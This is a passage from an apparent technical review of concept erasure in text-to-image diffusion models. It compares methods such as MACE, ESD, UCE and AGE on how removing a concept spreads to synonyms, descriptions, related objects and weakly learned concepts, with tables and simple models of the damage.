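However, the edits affected more than the erased word. Long descriptions lost 62% of their objects under MACE, 50% under ESD and 66% under UCE, although the erased word appears nowhere in them. General damage to the model seems too small to explain this. When other randomly chosen objects were requested by name, the success rate fell only from 94.4% to 91.6% under MACE, 87.8% under ESD and 93.4% under UCE. Long prompts may suffer more from general damage than names do, so it could still account for some of the loss. A pure avoidance edit, in Lu and colleagues' sense, would not have affected the descriptions. These edits seem to affect descriptions such as "wagging tail" as well as the word "dog", but less strongly, which matches the first prediction.

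It is less certain that the surviving dogs look ordinary. EMMA's classifier records only whether an object is present, and searches of preprints found no study in which people rated how typical leaked images look. The claim that the dogs look ordinary rests on what the prompts describe and on a few published examples. Automatic checkers also tend to favour typical pictures, so a classifier might miss strange-looking dogs that leaked.

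Researchers could test what removal erases with fairly little effort. They could generate images from the same descriptions and starting noise before and after removal, then have people rate how typical each dog is on Rosch's 7-point scale, without knowing which model produced it. The dogs generated after removal should get worse ratings if removal erases the most typical images first, and about the same ratings if it mainly cuts the link to the word.

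### Other tests of synonyms

In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) compiled 15 alternative expressions for each of 20 objects and held back five of them for testing. They used a vision-language model to check the images. Bui and colleagues erased five objects at once and prompted for synonyms, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck". They counted an object as present if it was among an image classifier's top five predictions. Both studies also tested the unedited model, so readers can calculate residual rates.

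| Method | EMMA's variants | Xue and colleagues' expressions | Bui and colleagues' synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| ESD | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| UCE | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In Xue and colleagues' tests, the rates for the erased names were 0.03 for MACE, 0.04 for ESD (the ESD-x variant) and 0.02 for UCE, so all three again leaked more on other expressions. SPM instead leaked more on names (0.43) than on other expressions (0.36), though it had also erased most of the related objects that should have stayed.

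These expressions don't isolate the effect of wording either. The five held back for "horse" include "thoroughbred", which is a kind of horse, and the other four contain the word "horse". *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) has a similar problem because it uses "boxing", a kind of fighting, as a synonym for "fight".

MACE's results agree well across the three studies, but UCE's vary greatly, probably because the edits differed in strength. In EMMA, UCE hardly affected other objects. Bui and colleagues' version almost eliminated the synonyms of the erased objects, but it also removed more than half of the images for synonyms of objects they meant to keep. Xue and colleagues' version did similar damage.

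This fits the formula for UCE. Replacing "cat" with "animal" is a small shift, so a synonym that receives part of it may not move far enough to change the picture. A larger shift can change the pictures for synonyms, but also for many words that should be unaffected. A method can therefore block nearly all synonyms without having captured the concept any more accurately.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, tested the opposite direction by erasing five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady", and then prompting for the tower by name. The unedited model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, a residual rate of 0.48. In EMMA, erasing names with ESD left residual rates of 0.46 and 0.50 for descriptions. The similar rates in the two directions resemble the symmetry in the UCE formula, but the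 match may be a coincidence, since the Eiffel Tower test covered one landmark and ESD is a different method from UCE.

The title of a painting can also produce a style that was erased using the artist's name. In an example from *Erasing with Precision*, a prompt for a painting of a starry night still produced Van Gogh's style after SPM had erased "Van Gogh style".

### Why descriptions might leak more

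Descriptions are longer than names, and SEE left open whether extra words alone weaken an edit. In EMMA, length can't be the main cause of weaker erasure. MACE's residual rate is 11 times as high for variants as for names, although the two are about equally long. The rate rises only from 0.33 for short descriptions to 0.38 for much longer ones.

*Growth Inhibitors for Suppressing Inappropriate Image Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2024) tested prompt length more directly, though only for nudity. It used 2,000 prompts in each of three length ranges, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

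| Method | Removal rate, 1–20 tokens | 21–40 tokens | Over 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| ESD-x | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SPM | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The paper concludes that prompt length has no particular influence on erasure. That seems right for most of the methods it tested, but ESD-u lost a third of its effect on the longest prompts, so length may still contribute to ESD's leakage in EMMA. A simple control would be to put the name back into the long description ("a dog, a loyal and energetic companion...") and check whether the dog disappears.

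EMMA's object classifier is much less reliable on images from edited models. Wei and colleagues labelled the objects in a sample of images by hand and compared their labels with the classifier's. They scored agreement as the number of labels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a picture contains a person, a handbag and a backpack, and the classifier lists those plus a suitcase, the score is 3/4. The average was 0.97 for the unedited model and 0.68 for the three edited ones.

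The drop exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the unedited images came only from names and the edited ones came from both names and descriptions. The score also counts every object in the picture, not just the erased one. Still, errors of this size could easily shift the residual rates.

False detections by the classifier are less likely to have created the gradient. With MACE, the classifier reported the object in 1.4% of images generated from names and 29.5% of those generated from long descriptions. For the real rates to be equal, nearly all of the detections in the second group would have to be false. Some false detections are likely, because descriptions set scenes that might lead a classifier to report the object when it is absent. But in the published examples for "apple", the fruit is visible under both kinds of description with all four methods that ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

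I find distance in the text encoder the most convincing explanation, although Wei and colleagues didn't measure the distances. The explanation depends on using the right measure of distance. Xue and colleagues found that in CLIP, "cat" and "puppy" both have a cosine similarity of 0.91 to "dog", while "guide dog" has 0.85. If suppression followed those figures, erasing "dog" would remove cats before guide dogs.

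But the edits act on the vectors of single words, and "guide dog" contains the word they target. In the description of the loyal companion, no word is likely to be close to "dog". "Tail", "playful" and "walk" would each shift only a little, but together they may still lead the denoising network to generate a dog, since it was trained on many pictures in which those things occur together. That would also explain why the generated dog is probably an ordinary one.

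## Losses among near non-members and weakly learned concepts

If suppression fades with distance from the erased prompt, it should also damage nearby concepts outside the category. Erasing "bicycle" should impair "motorbike" and may leave some unusual kinds of bicycle intact. Several benchmarks measure this collateral loss, mostly as a side effect to minimise, but it is also evidence about how removal spreads.

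### Damage stays close to the erased concept

Bui and colleagues built a test set called NetFive to map which concepts degrade when another is removed from a model. It has 25 object labels in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group starts from an anchor label such as "English springer". To find related labels, they generated 500 pictures of the anchor and counted how often an image classifier ranked each other label in its top ten. "Clumber spaniel" made the top ten for 315 of the springer pictures, "English setter" for 160 and "Border collie" for 39. The groups therefore reflect visual similarity as measured by a classifier, not typicality or the distance between words.

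They then erased each concept in turn, generated 500 pictures of every concept with the edited model, and recorded how often the right label was among the classifier's top five. The harm that erasing concept $e$ does to concept $j$ is the fall in that share:

$$\Delta(e,j)=G_0(j)-G_e(j)$$

Erasing "English springer" eliminated springers and clearly reduced the four related breeds, while nearly all of the other 20 concepts hardly changed. Bui and colleagues call this pattern locality, and it held for the other erased concepts and for Stable Diffusion 2.1. However, a top-five measure can miss small losses, and the classifier's confidence scores showed weak effects on more distant concepts.

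They also erased all 25 concepts at once and tested 25 related and 50 unrelated ones. With ESD, the residual rate, calculated here from their scores, was 0.63 for the related concepts and 0.81 for the unrelated ones. Among the related dogs and dog-like animals (Chihuahua, Tibetan mastiff, red fox, white wolf and hyena), an average of 94% were still recognisable. Even if the whole loss fell on Chihuahuas, 72% of them would have survived the removal of five other breeds. UCE destroyed almost everything in this test, including fruit and furniture, so locality depends on how much an engineer erases.

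Wei and colleagues found the same contrast in EMMA, where ChatGPT chose the five objects most similar to each erased one.

| Objects the model still drew | Similar to the erased object | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| UCE | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| MACE | 79.4% | 91.6% |
| ESD | 74.6% | 87.8% |
| CA | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 92.8% | 92.9% |
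| FMN | 80.3% | 75.0% |

After erasure with MACE, the model lost five times as many similar objects as random ones, and with ESD it lost three times as many. With CA, it kept nearly everything because CA erased so little. FMN removed none of its target objects, yet the model lost about a fifth of the random ones, more than it lost of the similar ones. FMN's damage therefore appears to be indiscriminate.

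The losses in SEE are much larger. Saha and colleagues report that the unedited model drew about 92% of the concepts it was meant to keep, while the edited models drew 53% to 68%, depending on the method and the checker. Losses were greatest for the concepts nearest the erased one. In one example, every method that erased "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

These averages include objects unrelated to the erased one, which makes them hard to reconcile with EMMA. SEE's elaborate prompts may partly explain the discrepancy. SPM also has the lowest CLIP score for kept concepts, although Komaei Koma and colleagues found that it left the model's compositional ability practically unchanged. The trend with distance is therefore more trustworthy than the overall level.

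### Goats, sheep and category membership

None of this shows whether near non-members degrade as much as *equally distant* members, which was the second prediction. The best available evidence comes from the EraseBench benchmark in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, which tests ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler. Receler inserts small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against adversarial prompts.

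For ten erased concepts, CLIP recognised visually similar non-members in 85% of the unedited model's pictures. The figure was 83% after UCE and 64% to 66% after the other four methods. UCE's advantage comes partly from weak removal, since the edited model still produced the erased concept in 42% of pictures.

EraseBench also has separate scores for kinds of cat, goat and seal, such as "tabby" and "Nubian goat", and for similar animals outside each category, such as lynxes, sheep and walruses. The residual rates below pool nine members and nine non-members.

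| Method | Members | Near non-members |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| UCE | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| MACE | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Receler | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Members lost more than non-members under every method. The edits may capture something about membership, but the members are probably also closer to the erased word ("Nubian goat" contains it), and nobody measured the distances.

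In some individual results, non-members were lost about as much as members, or more. After UCE erased "goat", recognisable sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while Nubian goats fell only from 98% to 70%. After MACE erased "cat", the residual rate was 0.50 for British shorthairs, which are cats, and 0.54 for panthers. By contrast, after AdvUnlearn erased "goat", 95% of sheep remained but only 6% of Boer goats. AdvUnlearn searches for prompts that bring back goats, which may have led it to erase other kinds of goat but not sheep.

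These scores are noisy. After UCE was used to erase "seal", CLIP assigned that label to 74% of the seal pictures, up from 53%. A likely cause is again that CLIP must pick one of the given labels.

Removal also does some harm that counts of recognisable animals don't measure. In the tests for "cat", an automatic score for freedom from visual defects fell from 88 to between 72 and 75 after removal. When 11 people compared pictures of kept concepts generated before and after UCE, they mostly preferred the originals.

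### What replaces the erased concept

According to the UCE formula, a nearer replacement should do less total damage. Bui and colleagues tested this by erasing each group's anchor with seven different replacements.

| Replacement | Example for "English springer" or "garbage truck" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | waste collection vehicle | Least damage, but weakest erasure |
| Close relative | Clumber spaniel, moving van | Best preservation of other concepts |
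| Broader category | dog, truck | Relatives still suffer, and erasure is sometimes weaker |
| Unrelated concept or empty text | "" | Effective erasure, but more damage to relatives |

Surprisingly, replacing "English springer" with the broader category "dog" did more harm than replacing it with another spaniel breed. One possible reason is that the model places "dog" further from "English springer" than it places the other breed, just as "vehicle" may be far from "car".

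Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), finds a replacement automatically. With $c_e$ for the erased prompt, $c_t$ for a candidate replacement and $\theta_0$ for the original model, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{c_t}\;\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_t)\rVert^2 .$$

The inner search covers the 100 words closest to the erased one and can blend several of them. It looks for a candidate that the edit has disturbed a lot, which is usually a closely related concept. The candidate must also differ from what the edited model now draws for the erased prompt, which rules out synonyms. Training then moves the erased prompt towards that candidate while restoring the candidate.

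When Bui and colleagues erased five of ten ImageNet objects, a classifier recognised the other five in 97.6% of pictures before removal and 95.6% after removal with AGE. It recognised them in 72.8% of pictures after MACE, 56.1% after ESD and 49.5% after UCE.

AGE erases a concept less reliably when the replacement is too close to it. When ChatGPT supplied the candidate replacements, AGE chose words like "chapel" for "church", and the erased objects disappeared from only 42% of pictures. With ImageNet labels as candidates, they disappeared from 93%.

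Adding the relatives to the list of preserved concepts involves a similar trade-off. *Erasing More Than Intended?* reports an experiment that erased "cat" while adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list one at a time. The similar animals improved, though some distortions remained, but cats gradually came back. Preserving unrelated things such as houses and boats didn't help. The UCE formula predicts this trade-off, as the worked example with bats and owls shows.

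### Locks, keys and people

Damage can also spread between things that look nothing alike but often appear together. In EraseBench, removing "lock" reduced the share of recognisable keys from 98% to between 30% and 83%, depending on the method. The share fell from 73% to between 36% and 70% for moons after the removal of "sun", and from 87% to between 68% and 80% for saucers after the removal of "cup". Captions mention keys and locks together, so an encoder trained on captions may well place them close to each other, even though a psychologist wouldn't class a key as an atypical lock.

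Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such losses directly in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*. They erased nudity, Van Gogh's style and tench (a freshwater fish), then prompted for people, stars and fresh water respectively. For each picture, they tested whether CLIP ranked the right word above 80 unrelated object names.

| Erased concept | Concept to keep | Before removal | Largest loss | Their method, ReCARE |
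|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | person | 97% | 11% (STEREO) | 94% |
| Van Gogh | stars | 89% | 5% (MACE) | 90% |
| Tench | fresh water | 95% | 62% (STEREO) | 97% |

STEREO, one of the most thorough methods, erases several learned versions of a concept together. MACE lost almost all the stars but kept people in 95% of pictures, so a method's average can hide a severe loss of one concept.

ReCARE starts from pictures of the unwanted concept and collects the words that CLIP associates with them. It groups these words, discards both the groups closest to the concept and those least related to it, and prunes the rest. For nudity, this removes words like "naked" but should leave ones like "person". Training then keeps the model's output steady for the remaining words and uses them as part of the replacement for the erased concept. ReCARE completely erased the target concept for ordinary prompts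 in all three tests.

Kim and colleagues checked their CLIP scores against human counts and found a correlation of 0.905. But AdvUnlearn's score for people was the second lowest with CLIP, at 36%, and the highest with a second image-and-text network, at 80%. The ranking of methods is therefore less certain than the problem itself, which is clearly visible in the published pictures. Their tests also show a drawback of AGE's gentle edits, which kept fresh water in 95% of pictures but left tench in 64%.

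### Erasing Grumpy Cat and keeping cats

Removing one narrow member reverses the usual task, because the engineer now wants to keep the rest of the category. In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) erased narrow concepts such as Grumpy Cat (a cat famous from internet memes), English springers and Elon Musk.

SuMa uses textual inversion, which learns a new word vector from a few example pictures. Early in training, the vector for Grumpy Cat produces something more like a general cat, and later it produces that particular animal. SuMa repeats this training several times, collects the late vectors as the target and the early ones as the replacement, and trains the model to map the target vectors onto the replacement vectors. The replacement is therefore a less specific version of the concept itself. For Grumpy Cat, its distance from the target vector was 0.98, compared with 1.22 for the corresponding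 ordinary word vector.

In a preliminary test, Nguyen and colleagues erased a single learned vector for a concept. Other learned vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or higher to the erased one also stopped producing the concept. The vectors that could still produce it had similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4. These results are consistent with suppression that weakens with distance from the erased vector, and with a fairly sharp threshold for whether the concept appears in the images.

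It is unclear whether a model can still generate other cats after SuMa erases Grumpy Cat. Nguyen and colleagues measured overall image quality on ordinary captions but didn't count Persians or tabbies. Quality fell only slightly after they erased springers and other subclasses, and more after they erased Grumpy Cat and other individual characters. In their example, the prompt for Grumpy Cat produced a toy cat, perhaps because training for the new vectors started from the word "toy".

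EraseBench comes closer to the missing test. After "goldfish" was removed, clownfish remained recognisable in at least 95% of pictures with every method except Receler, where the figure was 19%. For guppies, it fell from 65% before removal to between 15% and 39% after. Guppies may have suffered more because they are closer to goldfish than clownfish are, or because the unedited model already had trouble with them.

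### Concepts the model drew poorly to begin with

Two NetFive concepts, "bell cote" (a small open structure that holds church bells) and "oboe", were exceptions to the rule of locality. Erasing almost anything harmed them, including Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity. The unedited model had drawn both poorly, with detection rates of roughly 60% to 80%, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector".

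A small, equal amount of damage to every concept could produce this pattern. Suppose the clarity of a model's pictures of each concept follows a bell curve, and the classifier recognises every picture above some threshold. If an edit lowers the clarity of all pictures by half a standard deviation, a concept with 99% detection falls to 97%, while one with 60% falls to 40%. The weak concept appears to lose eight times as much from the same damage. Dividing by the original rate doesn't remove the difference, because the strong concept keeps 0.98 of its original rate and the weak one keeps 0.67.

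This would also explain some of the asymmetry in NetFive. If nearly any edit pushes oboes below the threshold, erasing "saxophone" will harm oboes more than erasing "oboe" harms saxophones, even if the similarity between the two is symmetric in the model.

Weakly learned concepts don't always lose more, however. When Bui and colleagues erased all 25 concepts with ESD, insects, originally detected 79% of the time, kept 84% of that rate, while furniture, originally detected 97% of the time, kept 67%. When Receler erased "goat", ibexes fell only from 46% to 45%, while bighorn sheep fell from 99% to 56%.

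A weakly learned concept is also different from an atypical one. A model may draw an oboe badly even though it is a good example of a woodwind instrument, and may draw a penguin very well even though it is an atypical bird.

### Semantic dementia

People with semantic dementia tend to lose knowledge of atypical items first and keep typical ones longer, the opposite of the pattern in the typicality hypothesis. In this brain disease, the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away, and patients gradually forget what words mean and what objects are. A patient may call a zebra a horse, or draw a camel without its hump or a duck with four legs, as most animals have.

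Rogers, McClelland and colleagues (2004) explained this with an artificial neural network that links names, verbal facts and visual features through one shared layer. During training, the network receives part of the information about an object, such as its name, and learns to produce the rest. Similar objects come to produce similar patterns of activity in the shared layer. When the researchers removed connections to imitate the disease, the network made errors like the patients'.

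This is because typical objects have many neighbours. If damage slightly changes the pattern for a robin, the new pattern still lies among those of other small flying birds, so most of the network's answers stay correct. A penguin's unusual features depend on a pattern that few other birds share. The same damage can move that pattern towards those of ordinary birds, and the network then outputs that a penguin flies.

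When damaged, the model behaves as if everything were pulled towards an average of all birds, though it stores no such average. An image model with general damage might similarly draw a more ordinary bird when prompted for a penguin. That image would pass a detector for "bird" but fail a detector for "penguin". Suppression aimed at "bird" should instead move the picture towards the replacement, such as an empty sky.

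### When each pattern should appear

Both kinds of damage fit into one simple calculation. Let $m$ be a concept's initial margin, meaning how far its average picture lies above the classifier's threshold in standard deviations. Let $s$ be its similarity to the erased prompt, $a$ the strength of the targeted suppression and $g$ the general damage. After removal, the margin is

$$m' = m-a\,s-g .$$

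Robins then become rarer than penguins only if

$$a\,(s_{\text{robin}}-s_{\text{penguin}}) > m_{\text{robin}}-m_{\text{penguin}} .$$

A hypothetical model draws robins successfully 99% of the time and penguins 80% of the time. Their similarities to "bird" are 0.8 and 0.4, respectively.

| Damage | Robins afterwards | Penguins afterwards | Residual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only ($a=0$, $g=1$) | 91% | 44% | 0.92 and 0.55 |
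| Weak targeted suppression ($a=2$, $g=0$) | 77% | 52% | 0.77 and 0.65 |
| Strong targeted suppression ($a=5$, $g=0$) | 5% | 12% | 0.05 and 0.15 |

General damage harms peripheral members most, as in semantic dementia, whereas strong targeted suppression spares them, as the typicality hypothesis predicts. In the middle row, suppression is stronger for robins than for penguins, but penguins still lose more because they started with less margin. An experiment with a weak edit could therefore find the opposite of the expected gradient even if suppression follows similarity exactly.

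If the model drew robins and penguins equally well, any targeted suppression would harm robins more. Researchers could therefore compare only birds with similar detection rates before removal. They could also pair each bird with an unrelated object that the model draws equally well, perhaps a penguin with an oboe, and use the object's loss to estimate the general damage.

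## Experiments that erase more of the category

An engineer who wants to remove penguins as well as robins can give a removal method more than the word "bird". Several recent methods also use additional prompts, example pictures or lists of members. According to the third prediction, these additions should remove more of the category but also do more damage outside it. According to the fourth, if a category has several centres, removal should be incomplete around any the engineer left out.

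### More prompts for the same object

Pham and colleagues argue that a concept occupies a region around its name, so an edit aimed only at the name may miss the rest of the region. Part of their evidence is the noise test on "a photo of Church" described earlier. At a noise ratio of 0.3, "church" was still among a classifier's top five labels for 91% of the pictures, and at 0.5, this fell to 54%. For cassette players, the figures were 74% and 37%. The test doesn't favour exemplar models over prototype models, however, because a single broad region around one average would tolerate noise just as well.

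They then removed five objects at once from Stable Diffusion: cassette players, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and French horns. They compared three kinds of training:

- **Name only.** The model learns to treat "church" as something neutral.
- **More prompts.** The model also learns to treat longer prompts, such as "a church beside a lake", as the same neutral thing.
- **Paired prompts.** The model learns to treat "a church beside a lake" as something neutral *beside a lake*.

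The table shows how often a classifier's top five labels left out the erased object, and how often they included the right label for five other objects (chain saws, gas pumps, tench, English springers and golf balls). AP is a method related to ESD that searches during training for concepts to protect.

| Method | Training prompts | Erased objects absent | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
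| ESD | Name only | 75.4% | 63.4% |
| ESD | More prompts | 95.8% | 48.4% |
| ESD | Paired prompts | 82.1% | 91.2% |
| AP | Name only | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| AP | More prompts | 95.7% | 63.6% |
| AP | Paired prompts | 83.6% | 92.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | Its usual search | 99.0% | 60.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | Paired prompts | 97.4% | 91.6% |

Adding prompts to ESD removed most of the remaining objects but also lowered the model's score on the objects it should have kept by another 15 points, which is consistent with the third prediction. Pairing the prompts greatly improved preservation with ESD and AP, but it removed the five objects only slightly better than the name alone and much less completely than unpaired prompts did. Only AdvUnlearn with pairs did well on both removal and preservation, perhaps because its adversarial search already covers many variations of a prompt.

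The trade-off is milder for a single object. When Pham and colleagues used ESD to remove only garbage trucks, the extra prompts raised removal from 93.4% to 100% and lowered recognition of the other objects from 83.1% to 72.9%. With paired prompts, removal was 99.6% and recognition of the other objects was 93.3%.

These experiments test unusual combinations. The prompts place the erased object in various scenes and at various distances, but they still name it. The other five objects are not closely related to the erased one. A golf ball, for example, has little in common with a church. Their losses therefore look more like general damage than the spread to close neighbours that the third prediction describes. In one test, Pham and colleagues left out the name and described Nintendo's Mario as a stocky plumber with a red hat and a thick moustache. Adding paired prompts to AP made the resulting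 pictures look less like him.

### Why pairing acts as a contrast

Training with unpaired prompts maps "a church beside a lake" to the same neutral result as "church" alone, so it removes the lake along with the church. Paired prompts include the lake in both the prompt and its target, so the church is the only difference the model has to learn.

A least-squares edit like UCE's shows the difference in numbers. Suppose the engineer uses $n$ prompts that combine "church" with $n$ different settings. As a simplification, each prompt's vector is the sum of a part for the church and a part for the setting, all of these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the ridge is $\lambda$. With paired prompts, the parts receive these shares of the shift from "church" to its replacement:

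$$\text{church: }\frac{n}{n+1+\lambda},\qquad\text{each setting: }\frac{1}{n+1+\lambda}$$

| Edit, with $\lambda=0.1$ | Church's share | Each setting's share | Setting's own content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 paired prompt | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0% |
| 20 paired prompts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0% |
| 20 unpaired prompts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 87% |

With a single pair, the edit can't separate the church from the lake, because the training prompt contains both. Across twenty different settings, the church is the only common element. Without pairing, the edit removes the church just as well but also removes most of the lake, the street and every other setting the engineer used. More instances therefore help isolate the concept only if the targets show what should stay.

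The calculation assumes that each word keeps its own part of the vector, but real text encoders may mix words together. Pham and colleagues found that attention-editing methods such as UCE often erased far too much when given whole contextual prompts, and they attribute this to the mixing. For UCE, they instead blended 0.1% of phrases such as "a man" into the vectors for a celebrity's name and added those phrases to the preserved list.

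They tested this by removing ten celebrities and having a vision-language model rate likeness from 0 to 100. The score for the erased celebrities fell from 4.5 with ordinary UCE to 2.8, but the score for other celebrities also fell, from 31.4 to 24.4. Blending in 20% lowered the scores to 2.5 for the erased celebrities and 10.1 for the others. Moving the erased point towards "a man" thus barely improved the erasure and damaged the likenesses of many more people, which fits the third prediction.

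When Pham and colleagues used paired prompts to remove Henry Cavill, prompts describing moderately detailed scenes, such as the actor listening to a man beside a bookshelf, best balanced removal and preservation. More detailed prompts weakened removal, possibly because the name contributes less to a long prompt. The number of prompts (5, 10, 20 or 50) made little difference.

### Blending prompts and adding pictures

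Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, try to cover the space between instances. In their method, TICoE, a language model writes variants of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At each training step, the method erases a random weighted average of their vectors:

$$e=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The weights change at every step, so the blend is sometimes close to one variant and sometimes in the middle. Random blends therefore cover the area around each variant as well as the midpoint, unlike erasing only the average of a robin and a penguin, which worked poorly in the earlier example.

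Li and colleagues erased "gun" and then ran an attack that searches for prompts that make the model generate guns again. The attack succeeded 38% of the time without the blended prompts, 26% with ten, 12% with twenty and 20–22% with forty or fifty. The final version of their method reduced the rate to 2%. Adding a few blended prompts seems to help, but the success rate didn't fall steadily as more were added. These rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the attack used only about fifty prompts.

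TICoE also trains on pictures of the unwanted concept, as does an earlier method called Co-Erasing, but the two affect similar-looking objects very differently. The table shows how often the model still produced each object it was meant to keep.

| Erased | Kept | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Co-Erasing | TICoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Camera | 92.5% | 68.3% | 87.3% | 39.7% | 92.1% |
| Gun | Phone | 98.0% | 79.6% | 93.9% | 53.1% | 95.9% |
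| Gun | Umbrella | 96.3% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 55.6% | 96.3% |
| Tench | Goldfish | 98.2% | 75.9% | 59.6% | 48.2% | 96.3% |
| Tench | Whale | 97.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 95.5% |

Co-Erasing's losses show how using pictures can extend an erasure to concepts it should leave intact. Cameras and guns are both compact, dark, handheld objects, so a picture of a camera may be closer to a picture of a gun than the word "camera" is to the word "gun".

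TICoE avoids nearly all of this damage, although its training objective includes no cameras and no paired targets, so a method can limit such damage without an explicit contrast. Li and colleagues attribute the result to features that TICoE computes from the images at several scales. But when they removed those features, they measured only how well guns stayed erased and general image quality, not how many cameras were preserved.

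### Several centres for one concept

A method can summarise a concept's instances as a handful of clusters instead of treating each one separately. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* does this with broad concepts such as "violence", "hate" and "illegal activity".

1. For each concept, the researchers write 400 prompts, each with a twin that describes the same scene without the concept. In one example, an "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing", and the dressing room, the lighting and the camera angle stay the same.
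2. The model draws four pictures for each prompt and four for its twin, starting from the same random noise.
3. CLIP's image network turns every picture into a vector. Subtracting the vectors of the twin's pictures from those of the original's gives 16 differences per pair of prompts. These mostly describe what the concept adds to a scene.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the differences into 16 clusters and calculates the centre of each.
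5. For each centre, the researchers train a short string of artificial word vectors until its CLIP text vector points the same way as the centre.
6. When a user enters a prompt, the software finds the most similar string. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the string acts as a negative prompt, and otherwise the software doesn't intervene.

With $p$ for the chosen string and $\beta$ for the strength of suppression, the last step subtracts one more term from the usual guidance formula:

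$$\beta\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr].$$

The paper calls the cluster centres "prototypes", but each concept has up to 16 of them, much like the clusters in Anderson's rational model, rather than Rosch's single prototype. The centres also summarise prompts that the researchers wrote, so a kind of violence missing from those prompts would have no centre.

The argument for several centres is that "violence" has separate modes, including bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which one direction can't all cover. In the published examples, two earlier methods remove the blood but leave gunfights and riots. In a larger test, the researchers used 4,703 prompts from real users and counted the pictures that an automatic detector flagged as inappropriate. TRCE is another recent method aimed at unsafe content.

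| Category of prompt | Unedited | ESD | TRCE | Several centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 40.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Hate | 21.2% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 16.1% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Sexual | 54.5% | 16.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 16.7% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

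The figures for violence give little support to the argument. ESD, which doesn't divide the concept into modes, already lowers the rate to 6.3%, and using 16 centres lowers it only to 5.8%. The detector may react more to blood than to riots, in which case it would miss a difference in how well the two methods remove riots. The paper doesn't break the counts down by mode, so the examples remain the main evidence that riots survive.

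"Illegal activity" fits the argument better. It covers things as different as theft, drug dealing and vandalism. ESD left 86% of the flagged pictures, while the method with several centres left 28%. But TRCE left only 18%, so using several centres is not the only solution. The ESD figures come from the TRCE paper, not a new run.

The researchers varied the number of centres from 1 to 128 for "sexual" and "shocking". As the number rose to 16, detections fell and the pictures matched their prompts less well. With 32 or more centres, much of the match returned while removal stayed fairly strong. The initial decline fits the third prediction, but the recovery doesn't. A likely reason for the recovery is that the software uses only the nearest centre for each prompt rather than adding up the effects of all of them. Smaller clusters then give a more specific negative prompt without increasing the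 total suppression. For narrow targets, the researchers used far fewer centres, with two for a cartoon character and one for an artist's style.

The centres for "violence" also show how erasing a broad category can affect non-members. The words closest to these centres include riots, blood and police, but also rugby and football, bartenders and waitresses, and black-and-white street photography. For "illegal activity", five of the 16 centres mostly represent graffiti and street art. The similarities are low, at most 0.23, so no single word is strong evidence. Still, a request for a picture of a bartender might be close enough to a "violence" centre to trigger suppression. The threshold should prevent some of these mistakes, but the paper reports no counts for bars or rugby matches.

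### Where the concept ends

Unlike these additions, two other methods explicitly define what belongs to the concept, one with a list of names and the other with a score for pictures.

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the concepts to be erased by their similarity in CLIP and uses a language model to name each group's parent. One group contains nine birds, including the jay, the macaw and the ostrich, and its parent is "bird". The method erases the nine listed birds but protects the parent, so only those nine count as part of the erased concept.

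It does this with a small add-on that changes a matrix by the product $AB$. Before training, Tu and colleagues choose $B$ so that it maps the main directions in the text vectors of bird descriptions to zero. Since a word vector $v$ changes by $A(Bv)$, training $A$ can't affect those directions. The part of "jay" that points along "bird" therefore stays and the rest changes, which is roughly the reverse of what UCE does when it erases "bird".

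Tu and colleagues removed at once 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content, then tested 100 objects they wanted to keep. The unedited model drew objects from these lists recognisably about 97% of the time.

| Method | Erased objects still recognised | Kept objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 4.2% | 65.0% |
| MACE | 9.2% | 50.6% |
| UCE | 7.8% | 47.9% |
| SPM | 65.0% | 63.5% |

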